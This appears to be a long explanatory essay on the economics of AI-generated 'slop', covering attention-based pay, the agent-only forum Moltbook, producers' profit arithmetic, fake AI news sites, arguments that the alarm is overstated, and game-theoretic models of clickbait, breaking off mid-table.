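*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) examines what happens when rewards don't depend on whether a person or a model made the work. Platforms pay by watch time, clicks and shares, and two works that attract the same attention earn the same. Labeling AI use does little to change this. YouTube says that disclosing AI use doesn't limit a video's reach or its ability to earn money, and Spotify says that responsible disclosure is no reason to rank a track lower.

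Cao models this as a market in which it costs something to find out how a work was made. Checking is worthwhile only if

g × Δq ≥ c

where g is how reliably a check can separate work that took long human learning from work that didn't (0 means not at all, 1 means perfectly), Δq is the difference in value between the two, and c is the cost of checking one item. If checking costs too much, everyone gets the average reward:

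p = λq₁ + (1 − λ)q₂

Here λ is the share of works that took long learning to make, q₁ is the value of each, and q₂ is the value of each of the rest. Suppose the first kind are human works, worth 10 each and costing 7 to make, and the rest are worth 2 each. If 80% of works are human, the average reward is 8.4, which covers their makers' costs. At 60% it falls to 6.8, and some of those makers leave. That lowers the average further, so more leave. Economists call this adverse selection, and the classic example is a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad.

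The model fits platforms imperfectly, because a platform pays for each video's own views, not for the average video. If viewers notice the difference and prefer the human work, that work will get more views and earn more, even though the payment formula ignores its origin. The spiral can happen only if viewers can't tell the difference or don't care. If they don't care, the view count still measures their interest correctly. Cao's argument is therefore more troubling as an account of what gets paid for when payment depends on attention than as a reason to think the count has lost its meaning.

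With AI-generated material, people can no longer infer effort from the kind of work that has become popular. An hour-long documentary used to take months to make, so anyone who saw that one had a large audience could assume someone had put in that work, even though the view count never measured it.

### Moltbook and audiences of agents

The last reason concerns AI agents, programs that can browse, post and vote with little supervision. Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit and meant only for agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and within days was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Some agents discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion about crustaceans, and screenshots spread worldwide.

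Moltbook's counts were misleading. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found an unsecured database showing that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each. Anyone could register more agents with a simple loop. An earlier crawl of nearly 100,000 posts found that upvotes were highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.979, where 0 means every post has an equal share and 1 means a single post has them all.

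Li tried to find out which agents were acting on their own. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at a steady rhythm, while one whose owner keeps stepping in should post irregularly. Li measured regularity for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Only 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another, until the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5%.

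Timing is indirect evidence, because an agent might also post irregularly for technical reasons. Li's best check came from a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of those who returned in the first six hours, against 36.9% overall, as one would expect if their owners were watching closely. A second check looked in the posts for signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, and found no link with timing. Li takes this to mean that the two methods detect different kinds of involvement, but it also means that the content of the posts didn't confirm the timing evidence.

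An upvote on Moltbook could thus come from an agent following its schedule, an agent whose owner had just told it what to do, or one of hundreds of agents that one person controls, and the total doesn't distinguish them. None of these votes is attention by the standards of the people who first wrote about the attention economy. Goldhaber held that only a sentient being can give attention, and Franck held that receiving it means playing a part in someone else's consciousness.

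That may be too strict for agents that run errands. If someone sends an agent to compare toasters, its visits to review sites reflect a person's interest, even though no person reads the reviews or sees the ads. Moltbook was also an extreme case, since it had no limits on posting and humans weren't meant to take part. It shows how quickly counts can go wrong when voting takes no effort and one person can cast hundreds of votes, but not that agents already make up a large share of the audience on YouTube or Facebook, which have a commercial reason to filter them out.

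### Were the counts ever good?

Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, argued in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that the attention platforms sell was already worth much less than advertisers thought. Automated auctions sell ad space in milliseconds, and buyers can hardly inspect what they buy. Some ads load where nobody sees them, some "viewers" are bots, and many people block or ignore ads. To trade attention in bulk, the industry had to standardize it, for example by counting a display ad as "viewable" if half of its pixels are on screen for one second. Hwang compared this market to the mortgage market before 2008, where standardized products hid bad loans, and warned of a similar collapse in confidence.

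If Hwang is right, the measure was already poor before generated content became common. His book appeared before image generators and chatbots were in wide use. It also suggests that a count can keep its role long after people have reason to doubt it. Advertisers, platforms and creators have built their businesses on these numbers, and each would find it costly to stop using them on its own. Spending on digital ads has kept growing since 2020, so the collapse Hwang feared has not happened.

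Advertisers have meanwhile looked for a better measure. In 2025 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, and the Media Rating Council (MRC), which audits audience measurement, issued guidelines for measuring attention to ads. They cover signals from the device, such as how long an ad stays in view, as well as eye tracking, bodily responses and surveys. These methods could catch some of what a view count misses, such as whether the viewer was a person or a script. They are expensive, so companies typically study a small panel of people and use a model to estimate everyone else's attention, which makes the result another proxy.

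The guidelines apply to advertising and don't change the view count shown under a video. An advertiser may soon pay according to an attention score that viewers never see, while the platform ranks the same video by predicted reactions and its creator earns money based on engaged views. Each of these figures could be more accurate than a raw view count, but using them would leave less of a common measure than before.

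## The case that paying for attention produces low-quality generated content

Many critics of slop worry less about what a view count means than about what people make to raise it. They argue that if platforms pay for views regardless of the work behind them, anyone working for money will look for the cheapest way to get views, and generative AI has made that very cheap. On this account, people don't need malice or bad taste to make slop, because making it is a sensible response to how platforms pay.

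The sociologist Mark Carrigan argues in *You can't understand 'AI slop' without understanding engagement farming* that, before AI, platforms had long taught people to get as much engagement as possible at the lowest cost, and that language models let them do it at scale. *After One-Click Video* (2026), a paper by a team of professional video makers, points to the content farms of more than ten years ago, which chose topics by ad price and wrote articles cheaply from templates. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, goes furthest, writing in the site's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* that the programs that pay creators for going viral are "almost entirely to blame" for the current wave of slop and disinformation.

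### The producer's sum

The expected profit on one item is

profit = V × r ÷ 1,000 − c

V is the average number of views the maker expects, r is the revenue per thousand views, and c is the cost of making the item. Someone who makes 100 items can expect 100 times the profit or loss of one, so making more helps only if the average item earns more than it costs.

That average can be misleading, because a few items draw most of the views. In the invented example below, a short clip either becomes a hit with 5 million views or gets 500. The careful clip is ten times as likely to become a hit. Both earn $0.20 per thousand views, about the most that the creators Digiday interviewed reported for YouTube Shorts.

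| | Careful clip | Generated clip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 | $0.10 |
| Chance of a hit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected views | 50,495 | 5,500 |
| Expected revenue | $10.10 | $1.10 |
| Expected profit | −$39.90 | $1.00 |

The careful clip does far better with viewers but still loses money. It would need about a 1-in-20 chance of a hit to break even. The generated clip is profitable only because it costs so little to make. If it cost more than $1.10, each clip would lose money, and making thousands would increase the total loss.

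A generated clip that fails earns $0.10, which covers its cost, so all the profit comes from hits, which earn $1,000 each. Someone who posts one clip a day has a 69% chance of going a year without a hit, compared with 7% for someone who posts 50 a week. Posting more therefore makes the income much steadier, as well as larger.

The result depends heavily on the rate of pay. At $2.30 per thousand views, the median for YouTube quoted earlier, the careful clip would make about $66 and the generated one about $12.55. Both would be worth making, so the argument is strongest for short video, where the pay per view is very low. The table also leaves out the maker's time. If a generated clip takes three minutes, a profit of $1.00 comes to $20 an hour, which is worth much more in some countries than in others.

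Adavia Davis, a 22-year-old American with a network of YouTube channels, has given real figures for such a business. His most lucrative channel offers six-hour history documentaries to fall asleep to, with scripts and pictures from Claude and a synthetic British narrator. Roytburg reports in *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire makes $700,000* (2025) that such a video can cost as little as $60. The network takes in $40,000 to $60,000 a month, costs about $6,500 to run, and gets about 2 million views a day. That works out at $0.67 to $1.00 per thousand views, so a $60 video would break even at somewhere between 60,000 and 90,000 views. (The rate is an average over all his channels, and the documentaries may well earn more.)

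Davis says his viewers are often asleep, but their watch time still accumulates. He has gamed engagement by misspelling words on screen so that people would pause and correct him, and by flashing a spider for a split second so that they would rewind to check what they had seen.

Weedon and colleagues point out that AI companies have charged little or nothing per item to attract users, and that higher prices could push out slop producers who depend on ads. In the example, an increase of one dollar per clip would wipe out the profit.

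### Koebler's "brute force" account

The example treats each clip's success as independent of the others, but producers can also learn from the results. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, another article by Koebler, compares them to a hacker who finds a four-digit PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on. The producer posts many variants, and the platform shows each one to some users. It then promotes those that draw reactions, and the producer copies the most successful one.

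Koebler contrasts this with MrBeast, the YouTuber, whose leaked handbook tells his staff to care about how many people click, how long they watch and how much of the video they finish. His videos are so expensive that he needs a good idea of what will work before he makes one. A slop producer can post a video to find out whether it works, because a failed one costs almost nothing. *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* quotes a 17-year-old marketer who claims to make eight to ten Shorts in under half an hour and to copy anything that goes viral "over and over".

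Copying a hit can be far more profitable than trying new ideas. Suppose close copies of a hit have a 1-in-50 chance of becoming hits, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a new idea. Finding the first hit takes 1,000 clips on average and costs $100. Making 100 copies of it costs $10 and should bring in about $2,000.

Those odds won't last. Unlike a PIN, which works until someone changes it, a format becomes less effective as audiences tire of it and other producers copy it. Davis says his biggest mistake was a promotional video that showed how he made his sleep documentaries. Within days he saw scores of imitations.

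Platforms can also limit how many guesses producers get at what will attract attention, much as a phone locks after several wrong PINs. X does this slightly by lowering the scores of an author's second and third posts in a batch, though someone with many accounts can avoid the limit. But X also occasionally boosts a little-seen post by a small account, which helps honest newcomers and also lets slop producers test their content.

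Ranking systems try to predict what people will do, so a producer who keeps succeeding has usually found something that people react to, whether or not they are glad of it afterwards. Koebler's claim that the intended audience for slop is the algorithm, not people, is therefore only partly right. Koebler's example, an 11-second clip of a creature that turns into a spider and then a giraffe in a shopping mall, had 362 million views.

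### Fifty videos a week

Jiaru Tang, Xiaoting Yu, Patrik Wikström and Kylie Pappalardo studied makers of AI-generated short videos in China between 2023 and 2025 and published their ethnography in the journal *AI & Society*. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026), a summary from an Australian research centre, a typical producer could make more than 50 videos a week. Successful clips could pass 100,000 views, and some formats, such as pets dancing on motorcycles, drew tens of millions. Some producers reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month. At 50 videos a week, that is roughly 12 to 32 Australian dollars per video, many times what a clip earns in the example above.

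The producers look for videos that have already gone viral, work out a formula, and test it before making videos in bulk, often for several accounts on different platforms. They treat individual videos as disposable experiments. This is close to what Koebler describes, except that these producers start from other people's hits instead of guessing blindly. The researchers describe the skill as knowing how to run such a system, and they caution against dismissing the results as merely low-quality.

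Tang and Wikström described one of these producers, Xiaonan, in an earlier article. He took up AI video as a side job after an internet company laid him off, and ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. In one July he made over US$5,500 from TikTok. He said he earned from the "productivity gap", meaning that he produced far more than people who don't use AI. Other producers took popular videos from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, added AI translation and narration, and posted them abroad in languages from French to Indonesian. TikTok's own advice to creators also favors quantity, recommending a continuous supply of fresh videos that don't need a big budget.

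Creators can also succeed without high volume. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a computer science student in the Philippines, makes one or two clips a day about a kitten and its muscular father, and spends an hour or two on each. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) reports that his channel had nearly 500 million views and he made $9,000 in his best month. He had added characters from the Italian Brainrot craze that month, so he too was copying what worked. But he writes the stories himself and says he makes them mostly for fun.

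Careful producers also benefit when videos take less work to make. In autumn 2026, people began using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to write programs that draw animated explainer videos frame by frame. *After One-Click Video* reports that its team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video with such graphics and now makes three to five a day, which is 15 to 25 times as many. The first author still checks each video, and someone who skipped that step could make even more.

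### Bonuses, richer audiences and paid lessons

Creator-reward programs pay people for going viral. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop, TikTok's program required more than 100,000 views in the previous 30 days as of August 2026. A producer whose clips get only 500 views each would need about 200 of them to reach that threshold, and posting 50 a week produces about 214 in 30 days. One modestly successful clip would also be enough. Either way, the payout can make it worthwhile to produce videos that many viewers despise. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* describes people in countries such as Pakistan, India and Vietnam who posted dozens of images a day across many Facebook accounts, hoping that Facebook would invite one of them into its bonus program.

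Differences in ad prices between countries make the business even more attractive. Weedon and colleagues say that many Facebook pages full of AI images come from places where production costs are a fraction of what Western audiences bring in. Suppose a generated clip costs $0.10 to make. It would need 5,000 views to break even if domestic views paid $0.02 per thousand, but only 500 if views from a richer country paid $0.20 per thousand. In 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, Gyan Abhishek, an Indian tutor, makes this point to his students while showing them a page that features houses shaped like roosters and giraffes and draws its visitors mainly from the United States.

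Teaching people to make slop is also a business. Abhishek told his students that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes, while another tutor put it at $3 to $10, according to Futurism's *AI Slop Free for All*. The two may have had different bonuses or audiences in mind, but tutors also have a reason to exaggerate. Xiaonan charged for access to a group where he shared his prompts and headlines, and many of his students were housewives, college students or people without work. Davis also sells an online course. Tutors can profit from slop even if most of their students never do, so more people may be making it than the platforms' payments alone would support.

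Some producers sell other things to the audience they have gathered. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram, describes an account that switched to repetitive AI-generated advertisements for weight loss.

### Facebook pages and French news sites

Producers can make money from attention even when the platform pays them nothing, by sending people to a website with ads. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) documents an early example. The study covered 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images and had a median of 71,000 followers. One post, a picture of a kitchen, had 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023. Many pages reused the same captions, such as "Made it with my own hands", under AI-generated pictures of carvings and cakes.

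Spam pages often put a link in the first comment to a site crammed with ads, and some of the site's content also appeared to be AI-written. Several older pages switched from links with clickbait titles to striking images and posted more often, perhaps because they thought Facebook's ranking favored pictures. Facebook was also showing people more posts from pages they didn't follow. These rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, which gave unknown pages a much better chance of finding an audience.

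DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that used many AI images, so their sample can't show how a typical page fares. They also inferred the profit motive from what the pages did, without seeing any financial records. Some pages grew by other means. Someone took over a touring band's page, which had about 9,400 followers, and renamed it "Life Nature", and it gained some 300,000 followers in a week. DiResta and Goldstein considered such jumps suspicious, and fake accounts may explain some of them.

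Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, has followed the same business in text. In early 2024, Google alerts began sending him to news sites whose journalists didn't exist. He had found about 75 such sites by May 2024 and 1,000 by February 2025. By July 2026 the count had reached nearly 15,000 in French, according to *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a press release from the publishers' trade body GESTE. Manach doesn't trust automatic AI detectors. He checks how many articles an author publishes, whether that author exists, and which sites share an owner or an advertising account. His list includes sites that are only partly AI-generated.

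Operators of fake AI news sites mainly target Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on people's phones. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that fewer than 300 operators launched over three-quarters of the sites, and that most exist to earn money from ads. Manach has seen 500 articles published under one byline in a day, including several versions of the same story, to raise the odds that Discover or Microsoft's MSN portal would recommend one.

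He also says that two operators made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. Readers spent a long time on a deceptive article because they were checking it and writing complaints, and Google's system treated that time as a sign of interest.

Success is as uneven here as in video. Krug and Manach's *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (2025) reports that only 251 of the 8,900 sites then on the list, about 3%, had appeared among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most. The audience-measurement company Médiamétrie found that its panel had visited 186 of these. Of those 186, 87% had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month, and 3% had more than 2 million. But some of the sites that never reached that top 1,000 were not trying to get into Discover. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* explains that some operators earn money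 from links that push other sites up the search rankings, which a site can do with hardly any readers.

### Twelve million views for seven euros

A video can reach millions of people and earn its creator very little. The fake Paris coup video posted by a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso drew more than 12 million views in December 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron complained that Facebook wouldn't take it down. The teenager said he had earned seven euros from it, or about 0.06 cents per thousand views. At YouTube's median rate, 12 million views would have brought in about $27,600. But his Facebook page wasn't in a payment program, and TikTok doesn't normally pay creators in Africa, though he said he had found a way around that. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025) adds that he charged ten euros for an hour's coaching in AI video, more than he said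 the video had earned, and that at least five people had contacted him about it.

Even so, the prospect of money had drawn him in. He had heard that TikTok paid creators and had seen pages with millions of views. According to AFP's *The Burkinabe high school student who angered Macron with his AI video*, he started with motivational videos, dropped them because they got little engagement, and moved to fake news. So the prospect of payment can shape what people make even if they are never paid. His case fits a weaker version of the structural critique, in which slop is a response to what people hope platforms will pay. He also had a motive unrelated to money, which was to scare people in France, whose media he accused of spreading falsehoods about the Sahel.

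Most of the reported earnings come from people who succeeded. Suppose 100 people each post one generated clip a day for a year, with the odds in the example above. About 31 will have at least one hit, and a journalist looking for slop producers will probably find them first. The other 69 will take in about $36 each, barely enough to cover their costs, and few people will hear of them. Some successful producers also have lessons to sell. Fortune checked Davis's figures against payout records, but that confirms only one person's income, not how many others tried and failed.

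A broader survey suggests that the success stories are unusual. TheWrap's *A 67% Majority of Creators Earn Less Than $10,000 per Year* (2026) reports on 5,095 creators of all kinds, 62% of whom said content wasn't their main source of income. By comparison, the Chinese producers' lowest quoted figure is 2,700 Australian dollars a month, or 32,400 a year. Nobody seems to have done a similar survey of slop producers that includes those who gave up.

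Payment also can't fully explain why the material that gets the most attention is poor. In *On the Internet No One Knows You're a "MAGA patriot" in Lagos*, Renée DiResta, the co-author of the Facebook study, describes the teenagers in Veles, Macedonia, who made money in 2016 by sending Americans to websites full of ads. They tried memes, general viral material, and stories about Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton before they tried stories that favored Donald Trump, which did far better. They also tested headlines and found that more outrageous ones drew more engagement. The ad money gave them a reason to publish, but they settled on outrageous stories because people clicked and shared them.

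## The case that the alarm is overstated

Misinformation researchers, scholars of culture and the heads of platform companies are among those who think the alarm is overstated. They start from the fact that the teenagers in Veles didn't create the taste they found. They don't share one theory, and two of their main arguments are in tension.

### Demand before supply

People complained about trivial entertainment long before computers. In *Walden* (1854), Henry David Thoreau asked whether anyone would try to cure "brain-rot", which he thought more widespread than the potato blight. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* (2026), a data essay, quotes the passage to show how old the worry is. If people already wanted light, emotional or partisan material, AI models have only made it cheaper to supply.

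Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, put this argument in economic terms. Each person would gladly watch or read many things that nobody makes, because too few other people share the interest to cover the cost. Cheaper production can change this. At $0.20 per thousand views, a clip that draws 10,000 views earns $2, which is a loss if it cost $50 to make but a profit if it cost ten cents. The audience can even be a single family, as with a generated video of a relative dancing. Kommers and colleagues add that such material needn't be very rewarding, because it takes so little to make or find.

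The argument also applies to partisan and false material. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) take this as evidence that demand, more than supply, determines how many people believe such theories.

Critics reply that platforms help to create the demand. Weedon and colleagues describe how ranking systems, bonus programs and autoplay together reward quick, emotional content, so the tastes people form in a feed partly reflect what the feed has shown them. Children are the clearest case, because toddlers rarely search and mostly watch what comes up next. In February 2026 the New York Times examined more than 1,000 Shorts that YouTube had recommended to young children and found that YouTube was heavily promoting AI-generated videos. One channel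 aimed at children had posted up to 50 videos a day.

Adults choose more freely, but only from what is in front of them. Weedon and colleagues compare slop to fast food, which many people really like but many also eat because they lack time or better options. OpenAI's closure of its Sora video app also suggests that people who tolerate generated clips in a mixed feed may not seek out a feed made up entirely of them. In a direct reply to Kommers and colleagues in 2026, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich object that the demand argument overlooks hidden social harms, lost privacy and the erosion of creative communities, according to the summary in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*. Viewers don't suffer these harms when they watch a clip, so their watching it can't show that it is worth them.

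### Finite attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier make a second argument about false content that people now apply to slop in general. A false story has no effect until someone sees it, and people's attention is limited, so only a limited number of stories can go viral, however many exist. Misinformation was already cheap to make and abundant before generative AI, and most of it went unnoticed. They argue that making more of it mostly adds stories that no one sees, because the bottleneck is the difficulty of reaching people.

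Simon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the worry that AI will make false stories more convincing. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and see little misinformation, so more convincing false stories would still not reach them. AI can also improve reliable news. They estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to outweigh this improvement. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 95 of every 100 articles people read are reliable and five are false. If reliable articles become 1% more appealing, people read about one more of them. False articles would have to become 19% more appealing to gain as much. If only one article in 100 were false, they would have to become 99% more appealing.

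This argument conflicts with the one about niche content. Kommers and colleagues think people want a lot of content that nobody has supplied, while Simon and colleagues doubt that many people are looking for misinformation they can't find. Both could be right about different material. One false story about a hated politician serves much the same purpose as another, so a thousandth adds little, but a generated film of someone's own nephew walking on the moon has no close substitute. The finite-attention argument is therefore strongest for interchangeable content and weaker where AI makes something people couldn't get before.

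Scarce attention is also a reason for concern. If someone watches 100 hours of video a month regardless of what is available, and spends ten of them on generated clips, that leaves ten fewer for human work. Weedon and colleagues cite the French Whisperer, a long-running maker of history videos, who reported that his views fell by roughly 60% over a year and blamed AI slop. His explanation is a guess, since a channel can lose viewers for many reasons, but it is possible because attention is limited.

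The fact that most generated items go unseen offers little reassurance, because producers depend on the few that become hits. A recommendation feed can supply the reach that Simon and colleagues considered the expensive part, as it did for the fake coup video that the teenager in Burkina Faso made on his phone.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that poorer countries might fare worse. Their doubts about personalized persuasion also rested partly on the limits of 2023 models, which had no direct information about individual users. But two of them have since repeated the main claim. Simon and Altay (2025) say in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the outsized effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. In *Generative AI and elections*, an article for the Reuters Institute, they again call the concerns "overblown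 in light of the available evidence".

They also think the alarm itself does harm. Constant warnings about fakes may lead people to distrust accurate news, and may draw attention away from scams and non-consensual pornography. A fake nude can harm the person it depicts even if only a few classmates see it, so the limits of public attention don't protect that person.

### Trash that people later valued

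In 1939 the American critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch, by which he meant formulaic commercial culture that borrowed the devices of real art. His examples included Tin Pan Alley songs and the painter Norman Rockwell. Many of those songs are now part of the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has his own museum. Kommers and colleagues observe that Greenberg's description of kitsch would fit AI slop fairly well, and conclude that scholars should study slop before dismissing it. They argue that even if slop is inferior, people can use it to express things that matter to them, as they have with other cheaply made, mechanical forms.

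Some AI-generated work has an obvious purpose. Before a tightly controlled election in Belarus, the opposition created a chatbot candidate named Yas Gaspadar, and one opposition figure joked that it could speak freely without risking arrest. After Turkey jailed the opposition leader Ekrem İmamoğlu in March 2025, his party generated a speech in his voice and played it to thousands of demonstrators. Young activists circulated pictures of riot police arresting Pikachu. Weedon and colleagues, who collected these cases, place them in the tradition of graffiti and samizdat, the banned texts that Soviet dissidents copied by hand or typewriter.

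AI tools also let more people do creative work. Writers can get editing and translation that used to be too expensive, and someone without a camera or crew can make a film. The artist Fabian Mosele told Weedon and colleagues that inventing characters outside the big studios' franchises was a way to escape corporate control over creative work.

The historical comparison is selective, because people remember the kitsch that critics came to admire and forget the rest. Greenberg's mistake about Rockwell shows that critics can be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone predict which of today's clips will last. The political examples are also limited, because the Belarusian opposition did not build its chatbot candidate for a share of ad revenue. Someone can admire the chatbot and still think that paying by the view produces rubbish.

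Renée DiResta adds that harmless slop can make harmful material easier to excuse. At the Columbia meeting that Weedon and colleagues report on, she described a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, which the White House posted in January 2026. Someone had altered it to make Levy Armstrong look tearful and to darken her skin, and nothing on the image disclosed the change. Officials dismissed it as a meme. DiResta argued that this defence worked partly because a year of cartoonish political images had accustomed people to synthetic pictures. If she is right, judging each item on its own misses its effect on how people receive other items.

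### Engagement as a sign of what people want

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. By this reasoning, someone who watches a clip to the end when they could easily swipe to the next one probably prefers it to the alternatives. On this view, experts who call the clip worthless are substituting their own taste for the viewer's. Emily Thorson, a political scientist at Syracuse University, makes a limited version of this argument in the Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026). She says that people who open a video app only to be entertained judge a clip simply by whether it entertains them. Those who come to learn something or to meet others may find generated content more of a problem.

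Some viewers enjoy AI-generated material. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* found that 68 of 516 Reddit posts and comments expressed enjoyment, while 305 mentioned some defect. The sample came from a search for "AI slop", a phrase people seldom use for things they like, so it probably understates enjoyment. A few commenters objected only to how something was made. One wrote "Good message bad execution" about a generated picture supporting transgender children, and another wanted a human artist to redraw it. Defenders of revealed preference would count such objections as a matter of taste.

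Meta's position is close to revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. Meta says in *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) that its upgraded system learns users' interests faster. Jagjit Chawla, a product vice president at Facebook, told CNET that the Reels feed treats AI-generated videos the same as human-made ones, according to ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels*. Users who dislike what they see can tap "Not Interested".

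Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the company's larger plan to investors on 29 October 2025. He said that social media had been through two eras, the first of posts from friends, family and accounts people followed, and the second of creators' content. AI would now add "yet another huge corpus of content" (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). The press naturally read this as a "third era", as in Engadget's *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content*, though Zuckerberg did not use that phrase. He had made a similar forecast a year earlier, which Hays reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming* (2024).

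On the 2025 call, Zuckerberg also said that better recommendations were delivering "higher quality and more relevant content", and that this had led people to spend 5% more time on Facebook. But Meta also makes money from that time, since ads brought in $50.1 billion of its $51.2 billion revenue that quarter. It showed 14% more ads than a year before and charged 10% more for each, which together explain nearly all of the 26% growth in ad revenue. Zuckerberg told the investors that good video generation would increase the "content inventory" on Instagram and Facebook and so should raise engagement. Responding to an earlier call, 404 Media wrote that such gains come at the expense of a shared reality and connections between people.

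Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, was more cautious in January 2026. In YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026), he compares AI to the synthesizer, Photoshop and computer-generated imagery, and says it will remain "a tool for expression, not a replacement". He writes that YouTube has learned not to impose "preconceived notions" on creators, since videos of soothing whispers and of people playing games once seemed odd and are now hugely popular. But he also promises to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content with the systems YouTube uses against spam and clickbait. Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) emphasized that promise, though Mohan's own heading was the milder "Managing AI slop".

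His two commitments are hard to reconcile with a strict belief in revealed preference. Clickbait gets clicks, so a company that suppresses it has accepted that some engagement is poor evidence of what people want. YouTube has commercial reasons both to allow AI-generated videos and to limit them. It takes a share of the ad revenue and offers its own AI tools, which more than a million channels a day used in December 2025, but it also needs viewers and advertisers to stay.

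Stat Significant argues that this second interest will keep slop in check. Above a level the essay calls "Maximum Allowable Slop", users get bored, advertisers leave and the platform loses money. The essay cites Atari as a precedent. In the early 1980s, publishers including Quaker Oats filled Atari's consoles with hastily made games, and the North American console market collapsed. Nintendo later revived it by imposing quality standards on outside developers, but that correction came too late for Atari. And a platform that keeps slop just below the level that drives advertisers away may still show far more than its viewers would like.

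Critics also doubt that platforms interpret the recorded signals correctly, since some come from bots and angry replies. Some of the Reddit users had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, but the slop kept coming back. These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, so we can't tell from them how often the controls fail. Viewers may also not know what they are choosing, since YouTube requires creators to disclose AI only when the result looks realistic. Someone who would avoid AI-generated history lessons can't do so without knowing which ones they are. It would take experiments, rather than appeals to choice or good taste, to settle whether engagement matches what people value on reflection.

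### What would show this side wrong

The finite-attention argument implies that generated content should make up a much smaller share of what people watch than of what creators upload. The most direct evidence against it would be that generated content accounts for a large share of watch time. Counts of new videos or articles can't test this. A large share of watch time wouldn't refute the demand argument, because its defenders would reply that people evidently like the material.

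Human work can lose share without losing any viewing. If people watch 100 hours of human video and then add 20 hours of generated clips, the human share falls to 83%, but they still watch 100 hours of human video. To show crowding out, a study would have to find that human creators lost views or income they would otherwise have had. It could, for example, compare subjects flooded with AI videos to similar subjects that were not.

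The strongest evidence against revealed preference would be that viewers regret what they watched. Researchers could ask people, some time after watching, whether they were glad they had, and compare the answers for AI-generated clips with those for human-made clips that drew the same engagement. They would need to ask some viewers before telling them which clips were generated. If ratings fell only after the disclosure, the two sides would still disagree about whether the drop reflected regret or prejudice against AI-generated material.

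The reassurance about misinformation would be undermined if generated material changed people's beliefs, particularly those of people who had not gone looking for it. Researchers would also have to check whether people had started to doubt accurate reports, because a large number of fakes could cause that doubt even if nobody believed them.

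## What models predict when creators compete for engagement

Economists and computer scientists use games to study how creators respond to the way a platform ranks and pays. These are simplified models in which each creator chooses what to make while expecting rivals to do the same. Researchers also run simulations in which language models take the creators' place. Surveys and experiments on a live feed can show how people react to the posts already in it, but they are less useful for predicting what creators will make next.

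### A game of quality and clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who each make one post and compete to have a platform recommend it. Each chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming, g. Quality here means effort that benefits the user, such as checking facts, and gaming might be an offensive tone or a sensational headline. Their main example uses three formulas:

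Engagement = q + g

User's benefit = q − g/t + b

Creator's cost = q + kg

Here, t is the user's tolerance for gaming, b is what the user gets from a post that took no effort, and k is the cost of gaming relative to quality, with 0 ≤ k < 1. The user accepts only posts with a benefit of at least zero, and the platform recommends whichever of these has the highest engagement. The creator of that post receives 1. All creators incur their costs whether or not they win, so a creator's expected payoff is the chance of winning minus the cost.

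Suppose there are two creators and one kind of user, with t = 2, b = 0 and k = 0.25. The table shows three ways for a creator to spend 0.3, and each one's chance of winning against a rival who plays the equilibrium strategy described below.

| Choice | Quality | Gaming | User's benefit | Engagement | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
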